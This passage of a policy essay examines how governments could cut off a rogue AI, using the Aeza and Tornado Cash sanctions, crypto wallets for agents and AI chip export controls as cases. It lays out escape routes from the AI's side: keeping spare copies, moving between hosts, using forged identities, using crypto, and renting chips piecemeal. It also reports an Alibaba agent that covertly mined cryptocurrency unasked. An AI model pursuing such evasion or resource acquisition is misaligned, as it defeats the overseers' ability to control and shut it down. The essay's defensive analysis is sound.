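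The AI could prepare for this by renting spare servers and keeping a copy of itself on each. Moving would then take only as long as switching to a spare. An idle server costs as much to rent as a busy one, so a small AI would have to double its budget for one spare. Storing extra copies on ordinary disks is much cheaper, but the AI would still have to find a machine when it needed one, or some program would have to start the search after the original went offline.

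### Designation against relocation

The sanctions on Aeza give an idea of how long governments would need to act against the companies hosting a rogue AI. Britain designated Aeza International 80 days after the United States did. Hypercore appeared on 3 July 2025 and was not sanctioned until November. In those four and a half months, an AI that needed a week to find each new server could have moved nearly twenty times.

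Governments can act faster when they have prepared everything in advance. A designation takes effect as soon as they announce it, and Autistici/Inventati's domain was gone two days later. But its bank took a week to act, and the official wind-down period was a month. Even two days could be enough for an AI with a spare server to move, and the designation would then list machines and accounts it no longer used.

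Governments are in a better position than this comparison suggests, because a willing owner would switch the AI off without any sanctions designation. If the owner refuses, police in most countries can get a warrant, and in an emergency they can sometimes act without one. Sanctions become useful when the machines are in a country where the police won't help. The target should then be the hosting company, because it has a building full of expensive hardware that it can't transfer over a network.

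Leaks would also do more damage to governments' efforts to isolate an AI. Stark had 12 days' warning. In that time, an AI could copy itself more than a thousand times over a single connection and look for somewhere to run at least one of the copies.

### Finding and identifying the AI

A designation needs a name, and taking away a running AI's computing power requires a location. A bank clerk can refuse a payment to Hypercore without knowing where Hypercore's servers are. A technician who has to disconnect an AI needs to know which machine it is on, but doesn't have to know what anyone calls it. (Whether a government can put a piece of software on a sanctions list at all came up in the case of Tornado Cash.)

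Governments knew Autistici/Inventati's name and could find out its location. Aeza's names kept changing, but researchers could follow its blocks of IP addresses because their history is public. A hosting company has good reason to keep its addresses, since they are worth money and customers' services may stop working without them. It can therefore be traced even when it changes its name. A rogue AI would have much less to move. It would need its weights and the keys to its cryptocurrency, and neither appears in the address registry. It could use a new address each time it moved, though transfers from an old wallet to a new one might still link the two.

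Names in a registry can also be false. In April 2025, somebody used a forged agreement to register a network in the name of metaspinner, a real software company in Hamburg. A simple comparison with public company records would have exposed the forgery. The network soon carried a large amount of malicious software, and the company had to give Recorded Future evidence that it was not involved. Others had done the same with the name of a Dutch construction firm. A government in a hurry to designate a rogue AI's host could easily list a victim of identity theft instead, which would freeze that company's bank accounts and leave the AI running.

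Even knowing that an AI is responsible could be difficult. RAND, an American research institute, examined this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as senior American officials responding to deadly cyberattacks, without knowing at first whether a foreign government, some other group or AI agents acting on their own were behind them. Their response depended heavily on the answer. If a foreign government is responsible, sanctions and threats could at least influence it. If a rogue AI is running on servers in that country, the government's police could find the machines, but sanctions would make the government less likely to help. The AI would benefit from this confusion whether or not it had tried to cause it.

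An exercise can show how officials might get stuck, but not how often real investigators would fail to find the answer. Real investigators would have more time and more records than the players.

Bollinger and colleagues, who studied how outsiders might detect escaped AI systems, found that the most revealing records are private. In the relocation example, the old host might notice that a terabyte has left one of its servers, though backups and video files are often as large. The new host would see a new account with a server that is busy day and night, as many customers' servers are. A payment company would see the rent payments. None of these companies would have much reason for suspicion on its own, and only someone who could compare their records would see a possible move.

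Aeza is a favourable case because researchers could watch its network from outside. Every network has to announce its addresses to receive traffic. An AI renting a server does not have to announce anything publicly. It deals only with the hosting company, so that company is the most likely to find it. Public routing data could show which carrier serves the building, but not which of the hundreds of customers inside is an AI.

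If investigators obtained the machine, they could compare the weights on it with those of known models. Finding weights stolen from a company that has never released them would be strong evidence. A match with a freely available model would prove little, because thousands of people run the same file lawfully. Investigators would then have to examine the software that controls the model, its messages and its accounts.

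They would then have to decide when to act. Switching off the first server they found would stop that copy but might warn any others, while waiting until they had found them all would give the AI more time to make new ones. Police who take down criminal networks often seize many servers on the same day for this reason. Those isolating a rogue AI would have to do the same without knowing how many copies existed, and a copy stored on an unused disk would show no activity until a person or program started it.

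## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software without an operator

Aeza and Autistici/Inventati both had people in charge who could decide whether to carry on. Tornado Cash, which the United States sanctioned in August 2022, is software whose core nobody can switch off, not even the people who wrote it. The sanctions cut its use by almost three-quarters, but the software kept working. In November 2024 a court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the following March the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list.

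### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. Thousands of independent computers keep copies of Ethereum's ledger of payments, and anyone can read it. The ledger identifies accounts by strings of characters, not names. But once someone connects an account to a person, anyone who knows the connection can see the account's past payments too, which is why some people send their money through a mixer.

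Ethereum also stores small programs, known as smart contracts, that run automatically when someone sends them money or data. Tornado Cash's pools are smart contracts. A user who pays 100 ether into the 100-ether pool gets a secret key, and whoever presents that key later can withdraw 100 ether to a different account. Anyone can see both payments, but not that they are linked. An observer who guesses which deposit a withdrawal came from has a one-in-five chance of being right if five people have paid in, and a one-in-a-thousand chance if a thousand have.

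At first, the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter the pools, close them or turn anyone away. People still ran other parts of Tornado Cash, including a website and middlemen called relayers, who pay the network's charges for users in return for a fee. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on optional features, but not on the pools.

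### The designation and the court ruling

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Later figures for the laundered sum are much lower, at over $2 billion from a Dutch court and more than $1 billion from American prosecutors. The $7 billion probably counts everything that passed through the mixer, lawful or not.

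Officials also wrote that the ultimate goal of sanctions is "a positive change in behavior". The pools' behavior could not change, and the developers no longer controlled them, so sanctions on the pools could work only as denial, whatever the Treasury intended.

Six users sued the Treasury. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and another had turned to it after a stranger linked his accounts to his home address. A district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024.

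The Treasury had relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it, such as the power to keep others out. He concluded that the pools are not property because nobody can keep anyone out of them.

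The Treasury also argued that the pools were property because its rules count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, whereas someone who uses the pools deals only with code. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. Services involve human effort, and Willett thought the pools were more like a tool someone uses to provide a service.

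The ruling also describes two practical problems with the listing. It had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. And since nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum, a stranger could put someone in breach of sanctions by sending them ether through Tornado Cash.

The ruling covers only the contracts that nobody can change. The court declined to decide whether Tornado Cash as a whole was an "entity" that the Treasury could list. A ban on using the software could apply even if nobody owned it, but Congress would have to pass that ban. Willett suggested that Congress might want to update the law.

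The Treasury didn't appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues" and presenting the removal as its own choice (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). Government lawyers then told the district court that the case was moot (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). The users objected (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, *A Whirlwind of Change*, 2025). Dismissing the case as moot could have left the Treasury free to list the software again. In April the district court ruled for the users and barred the Treasury from enforcing the designation.

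### Could the Treasury list an AI?

In one respect, a rogue AI would be easier to sanction than the pools, because it runs on servers, and every server has an owner who can unplug it. A person could also own any coins the AI held, so the coins would pass the ownership test that the pools failed.

It is less clear whose property they would be. The 1977 law covers property in which a foreign country or its national has an interest, and an AI is neither. The executive order the Treasury first used against Tornado Cash covers hacking that originates abroad or is directed by people abroad, at least in substantial part. If the weights came from an American company and the AI ran in a Virginia data centre, the case might involve nothing foreign. The Treasury could call the AI an entity, but the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether even Tornado Cash, whose token holders voted, was one.

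Lawmakers could settle this in advance with a short statute. Until they do, the Treasury would face less legal risk by listing foreign people and companies that knowingly serve an AI than by listing the AI itself.

### Prosecuting the developers

Governments have had more success against the people who wrote Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders, to five years and four months in prison (Rechtspraak, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, 2024). Pertsev appealed. According to DL News, the case centres on who should be held responsible when people misuse a decentralised program.

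The Treasury listed a second founder, Roman Semenov, in August 2023. It said that the founders had added sanctions screening to the website knowing it would be easy to evade, and that Semenov kept helping to run the service despite evidence that North Korea was using it (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2023). The 2025 delisting covered the website and the smart contracts but not Semenov (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

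In August 2025 a New York jury convicted the third founder, Roman Storm, on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Prosecutors want to retry those two charges. The retrial should start on 26 April 2027, and the charges carry up to 40 years in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm has asked the judge for an acquittal, and that request is pending.

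None of this affects the pools, which would keep working even if all three founders were in prison. The cases may deter other people from writing similar software. The Dutch court and the Treasury both stressed that the founders kept maintaining the service after its launch, so the cases may be a poor precedent for someone who releases a self-supporting AI and then abandons it. Threatening the developers of an AI that escaped against their company's wishes would achieve little, because they would probably already be helping to find it.

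### What the sanctions did to use

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treated the sanctions announcement as a natural experiment. It compared weekly activity in Tornado Cash's ether pools before and after the designation, using deposits and withdrawals from January 2020 to December 2023. The value of TORN, Tornado Cash's token, had risen until the day before the announcement, so the news seems to have surprised traders. TORN then lost about 60 percent of its value within days, compared with 40 percent when an attacker took over the token's voting system in May 2023.

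Deposits fell from an average of 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, for the combined drop of 72 percent that the study reports. The number of new accounts making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70. The study does not compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that was not sanctioned, and cryptocurrency was in a slump in 2022, so some of the lasting decline might have happened anyway. But the slump can hardly explain why activity dropped so sharply right after the announcement.

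Activity stayed low through the end of the data, but the balances recovered as people gradually put money back in after a rush of withdrawals. On average, the three smaller pools held more ether after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, held about 4,300 ether less. Brownworth and colleagues take the balances as a sign that users still found the mixer useful for privacy. That interpretation may be somewhat too generous, because some of the ether could belong to Americans who were afraid to withdraw it without a licence.

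Several parties handle a payment to Tornado Cash before it is final. Block builders gather pending transactions into batches called blocks, and block proposers choose which finished block to add to the ledger. The table shows how each part of the system responded to the sanctions.

| Part of the system | Response to the sanctions |
|---|---|
| Main Tornado Cash websites | Went offline |
| Large exchanges | Some blocked payments involving the listed addresses |
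| Block builders | Many carried on at first, but builders of 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash by late August 2023 |
| Block proposers | The two largest kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash payments, while some others never did |
| About 7,500 computers that keep the ledger | Made no visible effort to reject such blocks |
| The pools | Kept running |

Cooperation weakened with distance from the user. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post about the same research on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, notes that the people who process transactions can restrict access even to a blockchain designed to be open to everyone.

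Many large block builders began complying only after the district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, a year after the listing. Until then, they could doubt that the sanctions were lawful or applied to them. If governments want companies to stop serving an AI within days, it would help to settle beforehand whether such an order is lawful and whom it covers.

By the end of 2023, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash payments that the large builders still accepted, although it built only about a tenth of all blocks. Brownworth and colleagues fairly conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, but one willing builder was enough to keep the service going, just as a few willing carriers kept Aeza online. An earlier study they cite found that the sanctions delayed payments by only seconds. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the defiance of the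 sanctions to philosophical reasons. Money was not the motive, since blocks that included Tornado Cash paid fees 15 to 23 percent lower than other blocks.

So the sanctions drove away most of the users without stopping anyone determined to carry on. That still helps against a mixer, because it hides money less well when fewer people use it. With about 300 deposits a week, a thief who needed to make several thousand would account for most of the deposits. An AI doesn't depend on other users in this way, so if nine in ten hosting companies refused to serve it, the tenth would work as well as before.

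### Why an AI could not run on a blockchain

Nobody can switch off Tornado Cash's pools because every computer that keeps Ethereum's ledger has a copy of their code and can run it. The pools also need no income, since users pay a small fee for each transaction. An AI that could run on a blockchain this way would be nearly impossible to isolate.

A rough calculation shows why it can't. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas. An addition costs 3 units and a multiplication costs 5. A block comes every 12 seconds, and in the period that Brownworth and colleagues studied, it could hold 30 million units. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or part of one), with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A single token would therefore take

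37,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 9,900 blocks,

or about 33 hours, even if nobody else used the network and reading the weights cost nothing. Ethereum has raised the limit since then, but even a tenfold increase would still leave more than three hours per token.

An AI could use a blockchain to hold its money and apply simple rules for spending it, but the AI itself would have to run on ordinary servers. This applies to decentralised agents too, since each machine in their network has an owner and needs electricity.

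### Tracing and freezing digital money

The issuer of a stablecoin (a coin with a fixed value, such as USDT) can freeze the coins in an account by putting the account on a deny-list. When the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, the issuer Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin at the listed addresses. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so the ether in the pools stayed available to anyone with a key.

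Freezing can work on a large scale. After the Binance theft, companies and governments froze $2.7 billion, almost as much as the $2.87 billion that thieves stole in nearly 150 hacks in all of 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*. But the frozen money was less than half of what Binance lost. TRM Labs, which sells tracing software, expects automation to leave investigators even less time to act before stolen money is spread across several blockchains.

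Most freezes start when a victim reports a theft. An AI that earned its money from online work would have no victim, so an issuer would have no reason to look at its account unless someone had already connected that account to the AI.

Public ledgers also let investigators go back over old payments. In September 2026 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog, and accepted the forensic evidence that linked Sterlingov to it, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. A person who launders money has to worry for years about being traced. An old trail threatens an AI less, because nobody can imprison it. Tracing would hurt it mainly if investigators could follow a payment to a server while the AI was still there.

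Digital money is also useless to an AI until somebody accepts it for something the AI needs. This used to mean changing it into ordinary money first, usually through an exchange or a broker, but that step is becoming less necessary. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes markets where people buy and sell AI computing power with crypto tokens. An AI that earned tokens and spent them on servers could avoid banks, but it would still have to deal with the people who own the servers.

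### AI agents with wallets

Many lawful AI agents already hold digital money. A bank account normally requires a person or company with identity documents, but a blockchain account requires only a key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes free software that gives agents wallets. It also describes x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke currency and promoted it until the agent's holdings were worth more than $1 million.

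Marino and Juels argue that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that would not arise if agents had only ordinary money. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to stop or reverse, accounts don't carry names, and a smart contract keeps running after the agent that made it is gone. They would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, because an agent that can buy computing power is closer to being able to copy itself.

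Their best evidence for this is an agent that researchers at Alibaba were developing. Although nobody had told it to, it opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency, which means using computers to do work for a blockchain in return for new coins. The case suggests that an agent may seek money without instruction. It doesn't show that the agent could have kept the money or used it to keep itself running, since it was still using its developers' machines.

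Their other examples show agents losing money. One sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another, called AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in ether. A person can sometimes recover a mistaken bank transfer, but nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain. A rogue AI would be an attractive target for thieves because it could hardly report the theft to the police. More capable models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, though professionals such as Binance's engineers make mistakes too.

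Smart contracts might help an AI deal with brokers and hired helpers, whom North Korea keeps honest through repeat business and fear. A smart contract can hold the payment and release it automatically once the work is done, so neither side has to trust the other. But the contract needs a way to check the work. This is easy when the work is another payment on the same blockchain, but much harder when it is plugging in a server, because the contract then depends on an outside report that one side could fake.

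Marino and Juels recommend research on testing agents for these abilities before release, building off switches into the smart contracts that agents create, and adapting fraud detection to recognise agents. An off switch would help with an obedient agent that made an error, but a rogue AI could leave it out. Fraud detection doesn't need the agent's cooperation, so it seems the most useful of the three against a rogue AI.

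### Whether dealing only online helps a rogue AI

Digital money could help a rogue AI because the AI can open an account at any hour without a face or a passport and pay someone on another continent without a courier whom police could arrest. Marino and Juels argue that governments can control such payments mainly where people exchange coins for ordinary money or goods, and that an agent that avoids those controls can pay freely. Tornado Cash partly supports their argument, since people could still use it after sixteen months of US sanctions.

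However, unlike Islamic State, an AI has no cash to fall back on. It could use banknotes only by hiring a person, who could then steal from it or report it. Everything it did itself would leave a record on a public ledger or in a company's files. Most sellers would prefer coins with a steady value, and the issuers of those coins can freeze them.

These records are useful only if someone recognises what they show, and Marino and Juels warn that it may be hard to tell an agent's payments from a person's. It will probably also become harder to tell a rogue agent's payments from a lawful one's, because the number of lawful agents with wallets is growing quickly. If those agents mostly pay in stablecoins, a few issuers could stop a large share of all agents' payments, but they would still need to know which ones to stop.

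The hosting company is still more likely than an issuer to notice a rogue AI, and it can cut off the AI's computing power directly, which an issuer can't do by freezing coins. An AI with frozen coins can keep running until its next hosting bill is due, or longer if it has paid in advance.

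## Nvidia chips in China: controls on a commercial good

A rogue AI could not run on a blockchain, so it would have to buy, rent or steal access to AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs, out of China. Smugglers have still brought in hundreds of thousands, and Chinese companies have legally rented others in nearby countries.

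### Why AI chips are hard to deny, and why they might not be

Few honest businesses buy missile parts, so an order for them from an unknown trading company can look suspicious. But banks, universities, film studios and online shops all use AI chips, and companies in many countries resell them or rent them out by the hour, so a seller learns almost nothing about a buyer from an order for eight H200s.

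There are also a great many of these chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of computation. Figures in its *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A rogue AI on a single H200 server would use eight of those 22 million.

Production is much easier to control. Nvidia and a few rivals design nearly all advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest circuits. American export controls also apply to foreign factories, so the Commerce Department can regulate most of this chain. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. In November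 2026, BIS limited the ways to rebut that presumption for designers it has not approved, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A buyer that Nvidia turns away therefore has few other sources of new chips. But controls on factories don't affect the millions of chips already in data centres, which will work for years.

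The United States has also never tried to cut China off completely. For most of 2024 and 2025, it let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to sell the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming denial (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The think tank IFP estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could allow exports of up to one million chips. These sales earn American companies a lot of money, so the government weighs security against trade. It would have no such reason to sell to a rogue AI. The chips that China bought lawfully are therefore poor evidence of how well denial would work, and the smuggled ones are better evidence.

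### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate of the total from supply and another from use. For the supply estimate, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators find about a quarter of the total,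 but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

In earlier work, CNAS (2025) estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate through 2025.

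| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted shipments | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
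| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

The agreement between these figures is limited evidence that they are correct, because Zakaria started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its sales estimate. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

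The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

The controls have at least made chips more expensive. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At $25,000 per H100, a typical price in its list of cases, doubling the price adds $250 million to an order for 10,000 chips. It adds $200,000 to a single eight-chip server, which a rogue AI with any real income could probably afford.

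### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

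Prosecutors allege that a company outside China ordered the servers as if it would use them itself, and that brokers then sent most of them on to China. They say the company did not have the space to store or use so many. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop in time, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can work out what the smuggler did earlier. BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before prosecutors made the case public. By then, much of the equipment had probably arrived.

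Large orders attract attention. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and Nvidia required an inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed. A seller would be unlikely to send inspectors for one server. If a rogue AI wanted thousands of machines of its own, it would need people to receive, store and sign for them, and any of those people could plead guilty as Sun did. It could avoid most of this by renting machines instead.

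### Renting abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Japan, so no controlled goods crossed the Chinese border.

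Chinese companies used this freedom on a large scale. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwells through the Japanese provider Datasection, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). In November, before the bill had become law, BIS issued a rule that regulates the chips instead of the rental service. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.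 The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of those places.

The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explain, it applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those that take on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several sites that function as one. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

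*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the US rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Companies based in the United States don't need these licences if they file monthly reports.

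"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200 chips,

or about 95 eight-chip servers. At the rental price of $3 per chip per hour used earlier, a data centre's only Chinese customer could spend nearly $20 million a year before the data centre reached the limit.

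The effect on Chinese companies could still be large. The think tank IAPS estimated in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that rented chips could raise China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. If the rule stopped all such rentals, China would have over a third less computing power than it otherwise would. The loss will probably be smaller, because BIS can grant licences and some customers will rent through companies that hide their Chinese owners. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate such evasion and could punish them with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

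The rule would do little against a rogue AI directly. The AI would have no headquarters, and if it used the stolen identity of a company in Ohio, the data centre would have no reason to think it needed a licence. The rule also wouldn't apply until the AI rented hundreds of chips. But to comply, data centres will have to find out who owns their larger customers, and those checks could expose an AI posing as a company.

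### Identity checks for cloud customers

Cloud providers are still not required to check customers' identities as banks are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models. It had not completed the rule when the administration changed a year later. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule includes no general requirement of this kind. BIS does have a narrower requirement for exporters who want to sell H200s to China under the January 2026 policy. They must certify that there are checks on customers and remote access.

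ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs identity checks or something similar to enforce its existing controls, because otherwise it can't know how Chinese users are getting around them. This argument applies at least as well to a rogue AI, since an investigator looking for one would want to know which customers nobody has ever met.

But much depends on how good the checks are. The ready-made identities that North Korean IT workers buy would probably satisfy a provider that only compares a name with a photograph of a passport. A video call is harder to pass, though criminals already fake those. A provider would be more difficult to fool if it called the customer's company on its publicly listed number and accepted payment only from a bank account in the company's name. Providers are unlikely to do this for someone who wants one server for a weekend,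 because it could cost more than they earn from the rental.

The 2024 proposal covered only American providers and their foreign customers, so an AI could have avoided the checks by pretending to be American or by renting from a small company abroad.

### How fast a supplier can cut off access

The suspension of two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gives an idea of how quickly a large technology company can obey an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US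 Order*, 2026).

Anthropic switched both models off worldwide late that day, three days after launching Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. If "late" refers to Eastern time, this took less than seven hours. There was no vote in Congress and no public consultation.

The government called the letter an export control directive and cited national security, but did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It thought the problem was too minor to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied.

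The order's exact legal authority is less clear. It may have been an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something (VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*). BIS can send such a letter without first publishing a rule, which would explain the speed. But BIS had long held that foreigners who use software on an American server without downloading it are not receiving an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*), and the order seems hard to reconcile with that view. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning.

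Anthropic could switch off a whole model within hours, but it did not try to separate foreigners from Americans on a shared service, so everyone lost access, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. A company would face the same problem if a rogue AI were using its model through an account that looked normal. The company could cut off the AI by cutting off everyone, but it would be reluctant to do so for long, and the AI could switch to a competitor's model in the meantime.

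To cut off a rogue AI that has its own weights, a government would have to order whoever rents it a server to disconnect it. A hosting company can do this in minutes once the AI's account is identified. If the AI had bought its own chips, no supplier could switch them off, and someone would have to go to the building to do it, which would take longer.

### What a rogue AI could rent

Chinese companies had advantages that a rogue AI would lack. They could raise billions of dollars and had employees who could negotiate contracts and install servers. They were lawful businesses, so Datasection could sign a contract with Tencent openly. Selling the smuggled chips inside China is also legal, and New York Times journalists found nearly 100 stores there that claimed to sell them.

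A rogue AI might manage without these advantages because it could need so few chips. At $3 an hour, renting one chip for a year (8,760 hours) costs $26,280. The table shows what different budgets could rent at that price.

| Budget for a year | H200 chips | Eight-chip servers | How the order might look to a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $210,000 | 8 | 1 | An ordinary small customer |
| $1 million | 38 | 4 | A start-up or a university laboratory |
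| $20 million | 761 | 95 | A major customer, whose owners many sellers would want to know |
| $100 million | 3,805 | 475 | A large contract, which few sellers could supply |

A budget of $100 million would rent about 4,600 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour, or about 2,300 at $5.

$100 million would keep about 475 copies of DeepSeek's R1 running, at one server per copy. It could also pay for training. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 from, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $3 an hour, $100 million buys 33 million chip-hours, nearly 12 times as many. Failed attempts and experiments would use up some of this, and the AI would need good training data. But it would need far fewer chips than have been smuggled into China.

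Getting $100 million would be harder for the AI than choosing how to spend it, because it would lack North Korea's means of cashing out large sums. If no large seller would deal with it, it could split its order among many small ones. Training a big model works best on chips that are close together and connected by very fast cables, so scattered servers would be much less useful for training, though almost as good as clustered ones for running separate copies of a model.

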